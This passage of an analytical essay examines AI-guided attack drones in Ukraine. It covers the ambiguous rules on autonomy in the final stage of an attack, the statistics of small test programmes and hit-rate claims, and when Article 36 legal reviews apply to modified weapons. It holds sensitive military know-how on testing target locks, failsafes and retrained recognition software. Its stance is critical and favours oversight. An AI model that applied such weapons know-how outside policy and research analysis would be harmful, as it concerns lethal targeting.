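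However, UNITED24 Media also writes that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons with AI, which suggests that the ministry's rules are narrower or less formal than a national policy. Other accounts word the rule differently. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, while Small Wars Journal describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage. The Small Wars Journal version can hardly be right, since the state's own marketplace sells modules for automatic terminal guidance. A reviewer needs the text of the rule to decide between the other two versions, because a ban that covers only attacks on humans might permit a search for trucks, even though trucks usually have drivers.

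The meaning of "final stages" is also unclear. A pilot who confirms a lock at long range may have verified the target more than a minute before impact. Ukraine presumably accepts this, since its forces use so many such modules. A system that suggests targets and has a real approval step would also seem to comply. A weapon that searches an area without a radio link would not. Neither would a weapon that looks for a preset object and whose software makes the final identification alone, unless the ministry counts the planner's choice before launch as verification.

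The rules may loosen. Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the press conference where Kokhanovskyy spoke indicated that the government was discussing looser rules with defence companies. In NV's *Fedorov says robots and drones should replace troops wherever possible*, the former minister predicts that the next stage will bring systems that attack targets independently. The ministry's AI centre, A1, which opened in March 2026, seems more cautious. LB.ua's *Питання не в тому як досягти 100 автономності* ("The question is not how to reach 100 percent autonomy", 2026) reports that the centre follows a "human in the loop" approach.

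### Whether a country under attack should have to justify such weapons

Some Ukrainians and their supporters regard this debate as a peacetime luxury. Russia invaded, and CSIS describes Russia's work on the V2U as free of the ethical and regulatory limits that constrain the West. Fedorov argues that robots should do the fighting wherever possible to save Ukrainian soldiers' lives. Jamming strengthens the argument, since a rule requiring a human decision at the last moment can be impossible to follow when the radio link is gone. Despite his doubts about human control, Hoskins expects any country that faces an existential threat to use "whatever means possible".

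That prediction may well be accurate, but it does not settle what Ukraine is allowed to do. The law of war binds defenders as well as aggressors, so a country's right to defend itself does not allow it to attack civilians or use a weapon that cannot tell them from soldiers. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign goes further. He told The New York Times that autonomous target selection is a moral line that nobody should cross. His objection would apply even if the software made fewer mistakes than people do.

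Jamming is a strong reason to allow target lock, because the pilot can choose a target before the signal fails. It is a reason to allow an area search only where no pilot can get a view of the target in time. Soldiers may face such situations, particularly at long range, but someone should have to show that a given mission is one of them.

Ukraine has its own reasons to ask for that showing. Most of the fighting is on Ukrainian territory, so a drone that attacks everything it sees may attack Ukrainian civilians, or Ukrainian soldiers who have moved forward since its launch. Whichever side started the war, the main thing that could make such an attack safe is the commander's knowledge of who is in the search area.

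## Testing a modified weapon with few trials

A workshop may have ten drones and one afternoon for tests before the pilots want the rest of the batch. Ten flights will usually expose a fault that occurs on every second or third flight. They cannot show that a rare fault is absent, so the tester has to choose the flights carefully and the commander has to allow for faults the tests may have missed.

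### The order of work

Before the first test flight, the tester lists what the change should do and what it must not do, specifically enough for a flight to confirm or refute each item. For an added guidance module, the first list might require the drone to hit a car moving at up to 40 kilometres an hour after a lock from 400 metres in daylight. The second might require that the lock never jumps to another vehicle, that the drone never enters target lock before the pilot confirms, and that the crew can always stop the motors on the ground. People who make a change tend to think mainly about the first list, as the TLRS injuries showed. A tester who writes the lists after the flights can make almost any result look like a pass.

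The reviewer then works out which of the maker's test results still apply. Each result that does leaves more flights for the parts of the drone that still need testing.

Tests of the changed function come next, including some in the hardest permitted conditions and some with the radio link cut.

Regression testing comes next. For a guidance module, it covers handling, flying time, the failsafe outside target lock and the pilot's stop command. A tester can do much of this on the bench, without flying, and repeat the tests dozens of times in an afternoon.

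Finally, the commander limits use to the conditions tested. If every test flight took place in daylight against vehicles on open ground, the approval covers only those conditions. Units will find this step the hardest to accept, but a small test programme is not defensible without it. A unit that knows little about how often its drone fails has to rely more on choosing places where a failure would hurt nobody.

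### Ten hits in ten, then about ten in twenty

The published counts for The Fourth Law's TFL-1 module illustrate what a few trials can and cannot establish. Both counts come from the French newspaper Le Monde. As Velhan relays its report, a front-line unit bought a first batch of modules after a demonstration, and all of the first 10 launches hit their targets, including some in "radio shadow", where the pilot's signal does not reach. The unit ordered 30 more. The 412th Nemesis brigade bought 100, and one of its pilots, call sign Jazz, said that roughly half of the first 20 strikes succeeded.

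UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* gives the same counts and credits another website, so it is probably a retelling rather than independent confirmation. The combat figure seems to be a pilot's rough estimate rather than a logged total.

A module that hits in ten out of ten launches may still miss in later ones. With a true hit rate of 69 percent, it would score ten out of ten in about one of every 40 tests of ten launches, because 0.69 to the tenth power is about 0.025. Statisticians commonly use that probability as the cutoff, which gives a 95 percent interval of 69 to 100 percent. The interval contains the true hit rates reasonably compatible with the result. For 10 hits in 20 launches, the same method gives 27 to 73 percent.

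The two intervals overlap between 69 and 73 percent, so it may look as if a module with a 70 percent hit rate could have produced both results. But that would take good luck in one unit and bad luck in the other. A direct comparison puts all 30 launches together, with 20 hits and 10 misses. If the two sets of flights really had the same hit rate, the misses would fall among the 30 launches at random. The chance that all ten would land among the brigade's 20 is:

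C(20,10) ÷ C(30,10) = 184,756 ÷ 30,045,015 ≈ 0.6 percent

Here C(20,10) is the number of ways to pick 10 launches out of 20. Including results in the opposite direction that are at least as unlikely raises the chance to about 1.1 percent. "Roughly half" could mean 12 hits in 20, but even then the chance is only about 3 percent. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

This calculation assumes that nobody chose to report the ten-out-of-ten trial because it was perfect. About 20 brigades were using the module when Le Monde reported. If 20 units had each launched ten drones with a true hit rate of 70 percent, there would be a 44 percent chance that at least one unit scored ten out of ten, and a vendor would be most likely to mention that unit. With a true rate of 50 percent, the chance falls to 2 percent. Selection could therefore explain part of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain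 a perfect early trial if the module hits only half the time everywhere.

### What may have differed

Different targets could well explain why the brigade's results differed from those of the trials. According to Velhan, an engineer called Tony told Le Monde that recognising soldiers on foot is extremely difficult without advanced optics. In Snake Island Institute's *Frontline Insights & Current Investment Gap in Defence Tech* (2025), the commander of the National Guard's Typhoon drone unit says that Russian assaults now rely mainly on small infantry teams, not armoured vehicles. He doubts that a drone could get past the obstacles to a target it had recognised in a forest, especially in summer. By contrast, a soldier from the early TFL-1 trials remembered the module following a moving target from 400 metres. If the trials used vehicles and the brigade mostly attacked infantry, that alone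 might account for the difference.

Light and weather could also have contributed. Ukrainska Pravda's *Fighting in the Matrix* (2025) describes a Nemesis crew at a command post watching a Russian tank at night on a black-and-white night-vision stream. Such a picture gives a guidance module less information than a daylight one. The Institute for the Study of War reports that cloud and rain restricted Ukrainian drone flights around Pokrovsk in October and November 2025. Nemesis was fighting further west, and the dates of its 20 launches are unknown, so the weather is only a possibility.

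Makers' own tests can be even easier. WhoWhatWhy, an American news site, watched The Fourth Law attack an old Lada fitted with protective nets as it drove up and down a test road near Kyiv. The nets made the test more realistic, but an employee told the pilot to try "from 200 meters with a big dive", and a pilot under fire can seldom choose the distance and angle that suit the software.

The brigade's crews were also new to the module. The vendor claims, and UAS Vision repeats, that a pilot can learn to use it in about ten seconds. That may be true of the controls, but learning which targets the lock can hold must take longer. If inexperience caused many of the misses, the next 20 launches should have gone better, and a reviewer could ask the brigade for those results.

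Velhan writes that the ten trial launches hit their targets and that half of the combat strikes were successful. The two counts may not measure the same thing, because a crew might call a strike unsuccessful if the drone hit a tank without stopping it.

A brief note on each launch, including the type of target, would settle most of this. Suppose 8 of the 20 combat launches were against vehicles and 12 against infantry. The ten hits could be eight on vehicles and two on infantry, or four on vehicles and six on infantry. In the first case, the brigade should use the module only against vehicles. In the second, half the launches hit against both types of target, so target type makes no difference and the misses have another cause.

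The combat hit rate of one half may be better than it looks beside a perfect trial. CSIS estimated that unguided FPV drones hit 10 to 20 percent of the time, so one half is 2.5 to 5 times as high. The Fourth Law claimed a similar improvement of two to five times in a release reported by Litnarovych in *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone*. The combat result also fits another CSIS finding, reported by The Decoder, that one or two guided drones often achieve what would take eight or nine unguided ones. However, testing the claim would require the hit rate of the same Nemesis crews without the module, which nobody has published.

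### What a few flights cannot rule out

Errors that must not happen need more flights than hits do. Suppose a tester flies a drone 20 times near two similar vehicles, and the lock never jumps to the wrong one. If the true rate of such jumps were 14 percent, the chance of seeing none would be 0.86 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 5 percent. A clean run of 20 therefore cannot rule out a wrong target in every seventh attack. (This is a one-sided limit, since the tester only wants to know how bad the rate could be. A two-sided interval like those above would reach 17 percent.)

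The same arithmetic gives the number of flights needed for a stronger claim. To show with 95 percent confidence that a function works at least 95 percent of the time, a tester needs enough flights that a less reliable drone would probably have failed at least once. That takes 59 flights without a failure, because 59 is the lowest power at which 0.95 drops below 0.05. Showing 99 percent reliability at the same confidence takes 299 flights, likewise without a failure.

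| Result | True rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 hits in 5 launches | 48 to 100 percent |
| 10 hits in 10 launches | 69 to 100 percent |
| 10 hits in 20 launches | 27 to 73 percent |
| 80 hits in 100 launches | 71 to 87 percent |
| No wrong target in 20 flights | Up to 14 percent |
| No wrong target in 59 flights | Up to 5 percent |
| No wrong target in 299 flights | Up to 1 percent |

Several published claims about Ukrainian drones belong near the top of this table. Euromaidan Press reports that the Bulava, a longer-range attack drone, hit with all five launches in a trial in Donetsk region, despite camouflage and intense jamming. The conditions were demanding, but a drone that misses half the time would still hit with all five launches in one such trial in 32, on average. Vyriy's chief executive decided to fit TFL-1 in mass production after dozens of personal tests, according to TechUkraine's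 *The Algorithm of Victory*. If he flew 36 times without a miss, the tests would support a hit rate of at least 92 percent under the conditions he flew in, but the article does not mention how many flights missed.

Ukraine's Arms Monitor gives a hit rate of about 80 percent for the Lupynis-10 but does not give the number of launches. If the figure came from 8 hits in 10 launches, the plausible range for the true hit rate would be 44 to 97 percent, while 80 hits in 100 would give a range narrow enough to use in planning.

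If the lock jumps once in 59 flights, the tester cannot keep flying until the drone completes 59 flights in a row without a jump, because even a poor drone will eventually do that by luck. The tester can find the cause, correct it and start again from zero. Alternatively, the tester can plan from the outset to allow one failure, which requires 93 flights.

If all 59 flights are against the same car on the same afternoon, they support a claim about that car in that light, not about combat in general. A tester who spreads them over six kinds of terrain and light learns more about the drone's overall behaviour but has only about ten flights in each, and ten flights without a failure support a claim of at most 74 percent reliability for that condition alone.

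### Sixty combinations

The number of test flights becomes unmanageable once drones vary. A brigade that flies five types of airframe with four firmware versions and three guidance modules has 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations. Testing each with 59 flights would take 3,540 flights. Defence Matters gives the price of a Vyriy-10 with guidance as 18,500 hryvnias, so if every flight destroyed one, the programme would cost about 65 million hryvnias, or roughly $1.5 million.

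A defence ministry could pay that, but time is the bigger obstacle. At 20 flights a day, the programme would last 177 days. A company like NORDA, which releases software every week or two, would issue between 12 and 25 new versions in that time, so most of the results would be for software that the brigade no longer used.

The TFL-1 counts are out of date in the same way. They come from 2025, when the module took over for the last 400 to 500 metres. DroneXL (2026) describes a later drone with The Fourth Law's guidance whose operator can lock on from 1,000 metres, even to a vehicle moving at 80 kilometres an hour. The ten early hits are poor evidence of how well the later drone would perform at that distance or against a target moving that fast.

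Testers can cut the number of flights in some ways. Twenty well-chosen combinations are enough to try every airframe with every firmware version, and every module with every airframe and every firmware version, at least once. That would catch many outright clashes between two components, but one flight per combination can't show how reliable it is. Testers can also play recorded video from earlier flights through a new software version to see whether it still follows the right vehicle. This is quick and destroys no drones, but it doesn't test the steering, because a recording doesn't change when the software turns the drone.

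Flying fewer combinations helps most. If the brigade settles on two airframes with one firmware version and one module, it needs 118 flights, or about six days at the same pace.

### Combat as a test

Units can get evidence more readily from the attacks they already fly. These attacks expose the weapon to the real enemy, jamming and weather, and no test range can copy all of them. They also provide many more trials. If a fault occurs once in 200 launches, a series of 59 test flights has only about a one in four chance of revealing it, while a brigade that launches 1,000 drones a month should encounter it about five times a month.

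Pilots report such faults quickly. A workshop technician with the call sign Moderator, quoted by the Pulitzer Center, gets calls from pilots' positions at five or seven in the morning about drones that won't fly. A dirty connector can make a pilot lose control or video, so Moderator put connectors under a microscope to show soldiers what happens when they don't clean them. Few test plans would have checked the effect of dirt from a dugout. Between alerts, a crew of the 127th Brigade looks for flaws in the interceptor drones it built, according to NAE's *How Ukraine’s front line became laboratory for drone innovation*.

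Some brigades do this systematically. Conflits' *CODE 9.2, Ukraine's laboratory of contemporary warfare* describes workshops near the front that build a solution quickly, try it in combat and pass what works to industry. The Pavuk, a long-range drone now in production with Omnitech, began in a laboratory of the 3rd Assault Brigade. This is strong evidence that field feedback produces useful weapons, and developers have good reason to trust it more than a bench test.

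As with the altered Russian firmware, though, combat use mainly helps fix the faults that crews can see. Moderator also takes calls about drones that detonate on take-off, which crews can report because the explosions happen beside them. But if the same kind of drone locks onto the wrong vehicle behind a treeline ten kilometres away, after the video has cut out, the crew records a lost drone or nothing at all. A brigade could therefore make five wrong-target attacks a month without learning of any of them.

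Finding faults in combat also endangers the launch crew and anyone near the target. Testers can find many of the same faults with an unarmed drone on a test range.

Lost drones make even simple hit rates unreliable. Suppose a unit launches 100 guided drones. A reconnaissance drone films 50 hits and 20 misses, and the unit loses track of the other 30. If the unit counts only the attacks it saw, it reports 50 hits in 70, or 71 percent. The true rate could be anywhere from 50 percent, if all the missing drones missed, to 80 percent, if they all hit. It is probably towards the lower end, because a crew is more likely to notice smoke or a burning vehicle after a hit than to find a drone that missed and landed in a field.

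Estimates for the whole front have the same problem. At a demonstration in Finland in December 2025, Janes asked Oleksandr Voitko, deputy commander of Ukraine's 13th Unmanned Systems Forces Regiment, about Western analysts' estimate that destroying a tank takes up to 100 FPV drones. He said it takes up to 10. Sources also define failure differently. The Snake Island Institute, citing the British think tank RUSI, writes that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their targets. OSW gave the same range for strikes that fail to destroy the target, which is a different failure with different remedies.

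### Points for confirmed hits

Ukraine's points scheme, which includes a bonus for confirmed hits by TFL-equipped drones, affects which attacks are recorded because it gives crews a reason to document their hits. The ministry therefore probably knows more about successful attacks than it would without the scheme.

Crews presumably earn nothing for a miss, so a tired crew has little reason to report one. If a guided and an unguided drone strike the same truck within a minute, the bonus gives the crew a reason to credit the guided one. Crews may also save guided drones for targets in the open, where a second drone can film the result. Each of these habits would make the module look better than it is, even if nobody lies.

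The ministry could reduce the problem by giving crews a few points for a complete list of launches, including the misses and the drones that vanished. Crews would then benefit from keeping the record even when their launches failed.

A rising number of hits is no substitute for such a list. The Ministry of Defence and Brave1 say that AI-guided strikes increased tenfold during 2026, according to Defense Daily. Ten times as many launches at the same hit rate would produce the same increase.

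Hit counts contain even less information about civilians. At a hit rate of 50 percent, 500 of every 1,000 drones launched come down or explode somewhere other than the target, and the rate is the same whether they fall in empty fields or in a village. A confirmed hit on a truck doesn't establish who was inside. At the Nemesis command post, someone had to insist that the shape on the screen was a tank, and a picture that unclear will rarely show whether a person beside the tank is a soldier.

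Medical records can fill part of the gap, because doctors count the wounded whether or not a drone pilot saw them. The Institute for the Study of War cites data from a medical facility near Pokrovsk, passed on by the electronic-warfare expert Serhiy Beskrestnov, in which FPV attacks along roads caused 70 percent of injuries to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians. But this figure covers Russian attacks and combines soldiers with civilians. Records of harm done by Ukrainian drones would mostly be in hospitals on the Russian side of the front, where Ukrainian reviewers cannot read them.

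Future systems could make independent records more important. The BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine* reports a prediction by Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, that a soldier will one day press a button and the drone will find the target, attack it and assess the damage. If the same software identifies the target and assesses the damage, it may well record a bus it mistook for a truck as a destroyed truck.

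### A workable minimum

Research on military AI offers a reviewer more guidance on which conditions to test than on how many flights to make. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that AI can fail abruptly when conditions differ from its training, even in ways a person would consider irrelevant. They add that developers who keep adjusting a system to pass tests in one setting can make it worse elsewhere, even in settings its training covered. A workshop that tunes and tests its module on the same field behind its building runs this risk. It should reserve at least one site, one type of vehicle and one time of day for the final test.

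They also argue that no binding standards govern how states validate such weapons, and that existing certification procedures suit conventional systems. They would apply closer oversight to any weapon that depends on machine learning and takes part in targeting or the use of force. A drone whose neural network keeps it locked on a truck meets both conditions, although the US directive classifies it as only semi-autonomous. This threshold is sensible because the lock can jump to the wrong vehicle even if a person chose the original target.

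Lundgren and Wood write that systems that learn during use, and may alter their own program, almost certainly cannot undergo the testing required to field a weapon. More test flights would not solve this, because each result applies only to the version tested and the software could change before the next flight. Most known Ukrainian modules change only when someone installs an update, so a unit can keep one version for a few weeks and test it. If a vendor advertises a module that learns in flight, the reviewer should ask whether the unit can switch the learning off.

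In September 2026, Ukraine's Ministry of Defence and Brave1 put guidance modules from seven companies through the same trial. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres and hit it without further help from the pilot. První zprávy's *Ukrajina standardizuje autonomní útok. Pilot už nevede dron k cíli* (2026) reports that six of the seven passed and were recommended for purchase. The common task makes vendors comparable for the first time, and a brigade that buys one of the six modules starts with some evidence independent of the vendor.

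A reviewer should still ask how many runs each company had. If each had one, seven equally good modules with a true hit rate of 85 percent would produce six passes on average, and the one failure would be due to chance. The ministry wanted to buy the most effective modules as quickly as possible, according to Центр журналистских расследований's *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (2026), and that aim calls for testing whether a module does what it should. To learn whether the lock jumps to another target, the organisers would need a second vehicle in the picture. To learn how the module performs against the targets that the Typhoon commander describes, they would need dummies representing people on foot among trees.

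A reasonable minimum for a unit that has installed one of these modules itself is about three days of testing on a single combination of airframe, firmware and module. On the first morning, the tester repeats the signal-loss and stop-command tests 59 times each on the bench. The unit then makes 59 unarmed flights, 20 a day, with two similar vehicles in view and in varied light and terrain. In most flights the pilot can break off the dive and reuse the drone, but a few drones should fly on into an unoccupied vehicle with the link cut. The tester records every launch, including those that end before the lock.

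Many units will not have three days for testing. After 20 test flights without a failure, a commander still has to assume that one attack in seven could go to the wrong vehicle. That risk may be acceptable on a stretch of front that civilians left long ago, where every vehicle in view is Russian, but it is plainly unacceptable on a road that ambulances use. Further flights can justify wider use later. Combat launches can also count towards the total, but only if the unit decides beforehand which launches it will count and records drones that vanish as failures.

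An update to the module resets the trial count for the lock to zero, unless the developer can show that the new version doesn't change tracking or steering. Units will be tempted to skip the repeat trials, especially when a vendor updates every week. Vendors could help by releasing a tested version every month or two and giving the weekly versions only to units that agree to try them. At least one company, The Fourth Law, says it would welcome stricter rules. It told Ukraine's Arms Monitor that international agreements on military AI raise standards for testing and oversight, which it regards as a competitive advantage. The company could act on this now by publishing the number of launches its hit rate is based on.

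## Deciding whether a modification needs a new legal review

Test results show how a modified drone behaves, but not whether a state may lawfully use it. If lawyers have already answered that question for the original weapon, someone has to decide whether the workshop's change is large enough to require a new legal review.

### What Article 36 requires

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, limits the weapons and tactics its parties may use. Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon or method of fighting must determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Ronald Alcala, a US Army officer who teaches at West Point, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Field-Modified Weapons under the Law of War* (2023) that this duty binds Russia and Ukraine because both are parties to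 the protocol.

A legal review covers the normal or expected use of a weapon, not every possible misuse. A rifle passes review even though a soldier could murder a prisoner with it. Commanders therefore still have to judge each attack separately.

*Implementing Article 36 Weapon Reviews in the Light of Increasing Autonomy* (Boulanin, 2015) describes the usual steps of a legal review. Lawyers first look for a rule that bans or restricts the type of weapon, such as the one against blinding lasers. If there is none, they apply the general prohibitions on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, that cannot distinguish military targets from civilians, or that do severe and lasting damage to the environment. If no treaty or customary rule applies, they consider the principles of humanity and the public conscience. For a weapon with autonomous functions, they should also ask whether it can comply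 with the rules on targeting, which require an attacker to tell soldiers from civilians, weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and take precautions.

Most of the legal questions are quick to answer for an FPV drone with an added guidance module, because the explosive charge wounds people in the same way as before. The hard question is whether the crew can still direct it at a particular military target, and limit the harm around that target, once software steers the drone.

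Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so each state decides who carries out the review and what evidence they need. Boulanin found in 2015 that the vast majority of states had no review procedure. Alcala lists nine states as examples of those with formal mechanisms. Neither Russia nor Ukraine is on the list, though either may have a procedure. Someone judging a Ukrainian drone should therefore ask to see the review instead of assuming that one exists.

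A brigade commander's approval of a modification does not replace a legal review. W. Hays Parks, who reviewed weapons for the US Army from 1979 to 2003, concluded from the negotiating history of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that the duty to review weapons falls on the national government, for example its defence or foreign ministry.

### The American rules

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it regards legal reviews as good practice that customary law does not require. Its policy nevertheless covers modifications more explicitly than the treaty does. Andrew McKee, the senior lawyer of US Army Europe-Africa, and Christina Colclough, who teaches at West Point, describe the rules in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. A Department of Defense directive requires an authorised attorney to carry out a legal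 review of all new or modified weapons.

Under Army Regulation 27-53, the legal review of a weapon already in service lapses once the weapon is "no longer the same system or capability described in the legal review request". The army then needs a new review from an office acting for the Judge Advocate General, its most senior lawyer. McKee and Colclough interpret this as applying to changes that substantially alter the weapon's intended use or anticipated effects.

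Under the regulation's wording, whether a modified weapon needs a new review depends heavily on how the original request described the weapon. If the request described "an FPV drone with a target lock", the review may remain valid through dozens of software updates. If it named version 5 of the software and a range of 2,000 metres, version 6 could arguably require a new review. A vague description keeps a review valid for longer but makes it harder to tell what the lawyers examined. The best description would probably leave out the version number and state the limits that matter legally, such as who selects the target and what the drone does when it loses its signal.

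The Department of Defense also generally forbids units to modify weapons without authorisation. International law does not require advance permission, and Alcala warns that requiring it before a unit modifies a weapon, rather than before the unit uses it, can stifle the kind of improvisation that has served Ukraine well. A workshop could build a modified drone and fly it unarmed during the legal review, as long as nobody uses it in combat until the review is finished.

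### Where to set the threshold

Alcala thinks a national review of every field modification would be impractical in wartime. He proposes a new one only when a change substantially alters the weapon's mission, purpose or performance. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to make legal advisers available to military commanders, and he suggests that such an adviser could first check which changes meet this threshold. Lower levels of command could deal with the rest.

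His examples, mostly from conventional weapons, show roughly where the line falls.

| Modification | What it changes | New national review? |
|---|---|---|
| A sturdier firearm | Durability | No |
| An artillery shell with modestly more range | Range, but not the expected use | Not necessarily |
| A shell altered to scatter submunitions | One explosion becomes many, spread over an area | Yes |
| A grenade with added fins and a fuse that explodes on impact | How it falls and when it explodes | Only if it is no longer the weapon that lawyers reviewed |
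| Dropping grenades from a drone | How the grenade reaches its target | Possibly, as a new method of warfare |

It is safer to review a consumer drone modified to drop grenades, since the risk to civilians below does not depend on what the drone's original designer intended. Alcala considers such a drone arguably part of a weapon system, because someone has redesigned it to carry the grenade. The legal scholars Jeffrey Biller and Michael Schmitt argue that only equipment designed for attacks counts as a weapon system, so an ordinary truck does not become one when someone mounts a rocket launcher on it. By that logic, the drone might not count either, but Article 36 also covers new methods of warfare, so its use might still need review.

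Alcala words his threshold for a new review in more than one way, and the wording can change whether a modification needs one. In some places he asks whether the weapon's mission, purpose or performance has changed substantially. In another, he would require a national review when a change raises doubt about the weapon's legality. A new battery that doubles a drone's flying time substantially changes its performance but raises little legal doubt. A small software change can raise serious legal doubt without affecting the mission.

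Boulanin gives a lower threshold, writing that any modification that might affect a weapon's capability and effect should trigger a review. He describes this as generally acknowledged. Taken literally, this threshold would cover almost everything a Ukrainian drone workshop does. The two positions are compatible if "review" can mean a short check by a unit's lawyer for small changes and a full national review for large ones.

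### A target lock, a failsafe and tanks covered in tyres

Adding a target lock to a drone does not change its mission or purpose, since the crew still uses it to destroy vehicles that a pilot has chosen. The lock does change the drone's performance substantially, because the drone may hit more often under jamming and can complete an attack that nobody can cancel. The loss of control after the lock is a strong reason for a new review, while the higher hit rate is a weak one because a more accurate weapon usually makes it easier to spare civilians.

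A state should therefore carry out a national review when it first adopts this kind of module. Armies have long used missiles that steer themselves to a target after launch, so the lock is unlikely to be unlawful in itself. The review would mostly set conditions, such as barring pilots from locking onto a vehicle when the software could confuse it with others nearby. It could then cover the same module on many types of drone, as long as a legal adviser confirms each time that there is test evidence for the module on that type. Without that evidence, the adviser can't know whether the conditions would work on that drone.

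The threshold works less well for a changed failsafe. Suppose a workshop alters a drone so that it flies on for ten seconds after losing its signal, instead of stopping its motors after one and a half. Its mission, purpose and performance in a successful attack are unchanged. But at 80 kilometres an hour it now travels about 220 metres before it falls, compared with 33. This hardly matters over empty fields, but near a village the extra distance could bring an armed drone down among houses. None of Alcala's examples settles whether "performance" includes what a weapon does when an attack fails. His test of legal doubt works better here, because the change affects whether the crew can limit the weapon's effects. A unit's legal adviser could approve the longer delay for open country and refer it upwards if the unit wants to fly near homes.

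A legal review may not catch every danger in a failsafe. When the developers of the Russian TLRS firmware removed the pilot's ability to stop the motors, the launch crew was probably most at risk. The law of weapons mainly protects civilians and enemy soldiers, so a lawyer could correctly find such a drone lawful even if an engineer judged it too dangerous to stand near.

The hardest case is a scenario that McKee and Colclough describe from a May 2025 symposium on the future of warfare. An enemy put tyres on its tanks, and an autonomous weapon's sensors no longer recognised the tanks as military targets. The weapon's users responded with a software update. McKee and Colclough write that such updates may have to reach the field within hours, and they leave open when retraining a system that has already passed review should require a new one.

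The update may endanger civilians, even though Alcala's threshold seems at first to call for no new review. The weapon still targets tanks, and the update only restores the performance it had before the enemy started using tyres. But the retrained software may have learned to associate tyres with tanks. Tractors and lorries carry tyres, and farmers stack old ones in yards and use them to weigh down the covers on animal feed.

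Suppose the old software mistook 2 percent of civilian vehicles for tanks, and the retrained version mistakes 8 percent. A tester who shows both versions only pictures of tanks will conclude that the update worked, even though it puts four times as many civilian vehicles at risk. A reviewer will see this substantial change in performance only by testing both versions on things the weapon must not attack.

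The unit can check quickly by running the old and new software on the same 200 pictures of civilian vehicles, including some with tyres on or around them. With the error rates above, the old version would wrongly flag about 4 and the new one about 16, a difference that would rarely occur by chance. If the new version makes no more of these errors than the old one, and the permitted types of target and the operator's role are the same, a legal adviser can reasonably record that the earlier review still applies. If the errors rise, or if someone has added a new type of target, the update should get a full review before the unit uses it without a human approving each target. In the meantime, the unit can keep using the old version, which misses the disguised tanks but was lawful when the lawyers examined it.

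None of these versions of the threshold specifies what to compare the modified weapon with, which matters when changes are small and frequent. A company that releases software every week can make 20 updates that each look minor compared with the previous version but together turn a module that follows a marked truck into one that finds trucks by itself. The modified weapon should always be compared with the version that the lawyers reviewed. The American regulation sets this baseline by referring back to the original request.

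### Who should carry out the review

McKee and Colclough argue that the US Army's central system for legal reviews cannot keep up with innovation at the front. One office, the National Security Law Division, conducts most of the army's reviews, so a delay there holds up most of them. Parks, however, knew of no backlog caused by legal reviews. In urgent cases where lawyers had already reviewed the weapon, his office gave a spoken opinion and followed it with a written one within a day or two.

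But Parks left the post in 2003, and the number of changes is now very different. Ukraine's Defence Ministry codified 650 unmanned aircraft systems in under nine months of 2026, or about 17 a week. If each review took one lawyer two days, seven lawyers could handle them. If 100 units also sent in one modification each a week, the ministry would need another 40 lawyers, plus engineers to explain what had changed. A central office can probably review new models, but not every modification that workshops make afterwards.

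McKee and Colclough propose three reforms, any of which the army could adopt without the others.

Under a local-first approach, unit lawyers would do preliminary reviews, and final approval would move up the chain of military lawyers as a weapon matured. In peacetime, a brigade's lawyer could draft the review while soldiers were still experimenting, and the central office would complete it after the army bought the weapon. During combat operations, lawyers at lower levels would have more authority to give approval.

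Relying on the unit's lawyer would be the fastest arrangement, and the lawyer can walk into the workshop and ask what the technicians did. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, offers a precedent. Most of the experts who drafted it thought that an opinion from a legal adviser at the relevant level of command was enough before using a cyber capability. The comparison is limited, because a cyber tool may serve a single operation whose target the lawyer knows, while a unit can fit the same guidance module to hundreds of drones and send them against targets nobody has yet seen.

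A unit lawyer rarely has the technical evidence needed for a review. Boulanin reports that experienced practitioners recommend combining legal, operational, medical and technical expertise, examining data from the maker and the user, and running further tests if necessary. A brigade's lawyer may have a vendor's brochure and a page of notes on 20 test flights. That is enough to establish that a module steers the drone after a lock, and therefore that the change is substantial, but not to judge whether retrained software confuses tractors with tanks. With retrained software, even deciding whether anything important has changed is a technical question.

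The lawyer's independence is a separate problem, because the lawyer advises the commander who approved the modification and whose soldiers may die if the drones don't get through the jamming. Even an honest lawyer can feel that pressure. Sending the opinion up the legal chain, as McKee and Colclough suggest, gives the lawyer someone to answer to besides the commander. It helps most if the senior lawyers see every preliminary opinion, because if they see only the changes a unit lawyer refers to them, they won't learn about those the lawyer decided needed no further review.

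Some units may have no suitable lawyer. Article 82 requires advisers only "when necessary" and at "the appropriate level", and states differ on whether that means every brigade or only large headquarters.

A theatre command, which is responsible for a whole region of operations, could have delegated authority to approve certain categories of weapon. In one version, the central office would review the base system and the theatre's lawyers would review later modifications. The army would also define more strictly what counts as a substantial modification.

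Review at theatre command is the most promising of the three for drones. A theatre command can employ engineers as well as lawyers, and it is further removed from the commander who wants the weapon soon. It also receives the same module from many units, so one review can serve them all. If ten brigades fit the same version of a guidance module to the same drone, their local lawyers might reach different conclusions, each from a small set of test flights. A theatre office could combine the flights and reach one conclusion from better evidence.

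The central review of the base system could set limits within which updates need no further legal decision. These limits might require that the pilot choose every target, that the software never move a lock to another object, and that the drone come down within a stated distance of where it lost its signal. Theatre lawyers would then mainly check whether a modification stays within the limits. This would still require testing, but it is a more precise question than whether a change is substantial.

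The National Security Law Division could create a central board with authority to set priorities and speed up critical cases. McKee and Colclough suggest that AI could help screen and rank requests.

A board of this kind would keep decisions consistent and independent of units. But it would not produce test data, and without good evidence its quick decisions would be guesses. The screening would also rely on how units describe their changes. A workshop that writes "updated recognition library" may have added three new types of target without meaning to hide anything, and the software could rank the request as routine. A short form with fixed questions about the pilot's role, the types of target and the response to signal loss would probably improve the screening more than a better AI model would.

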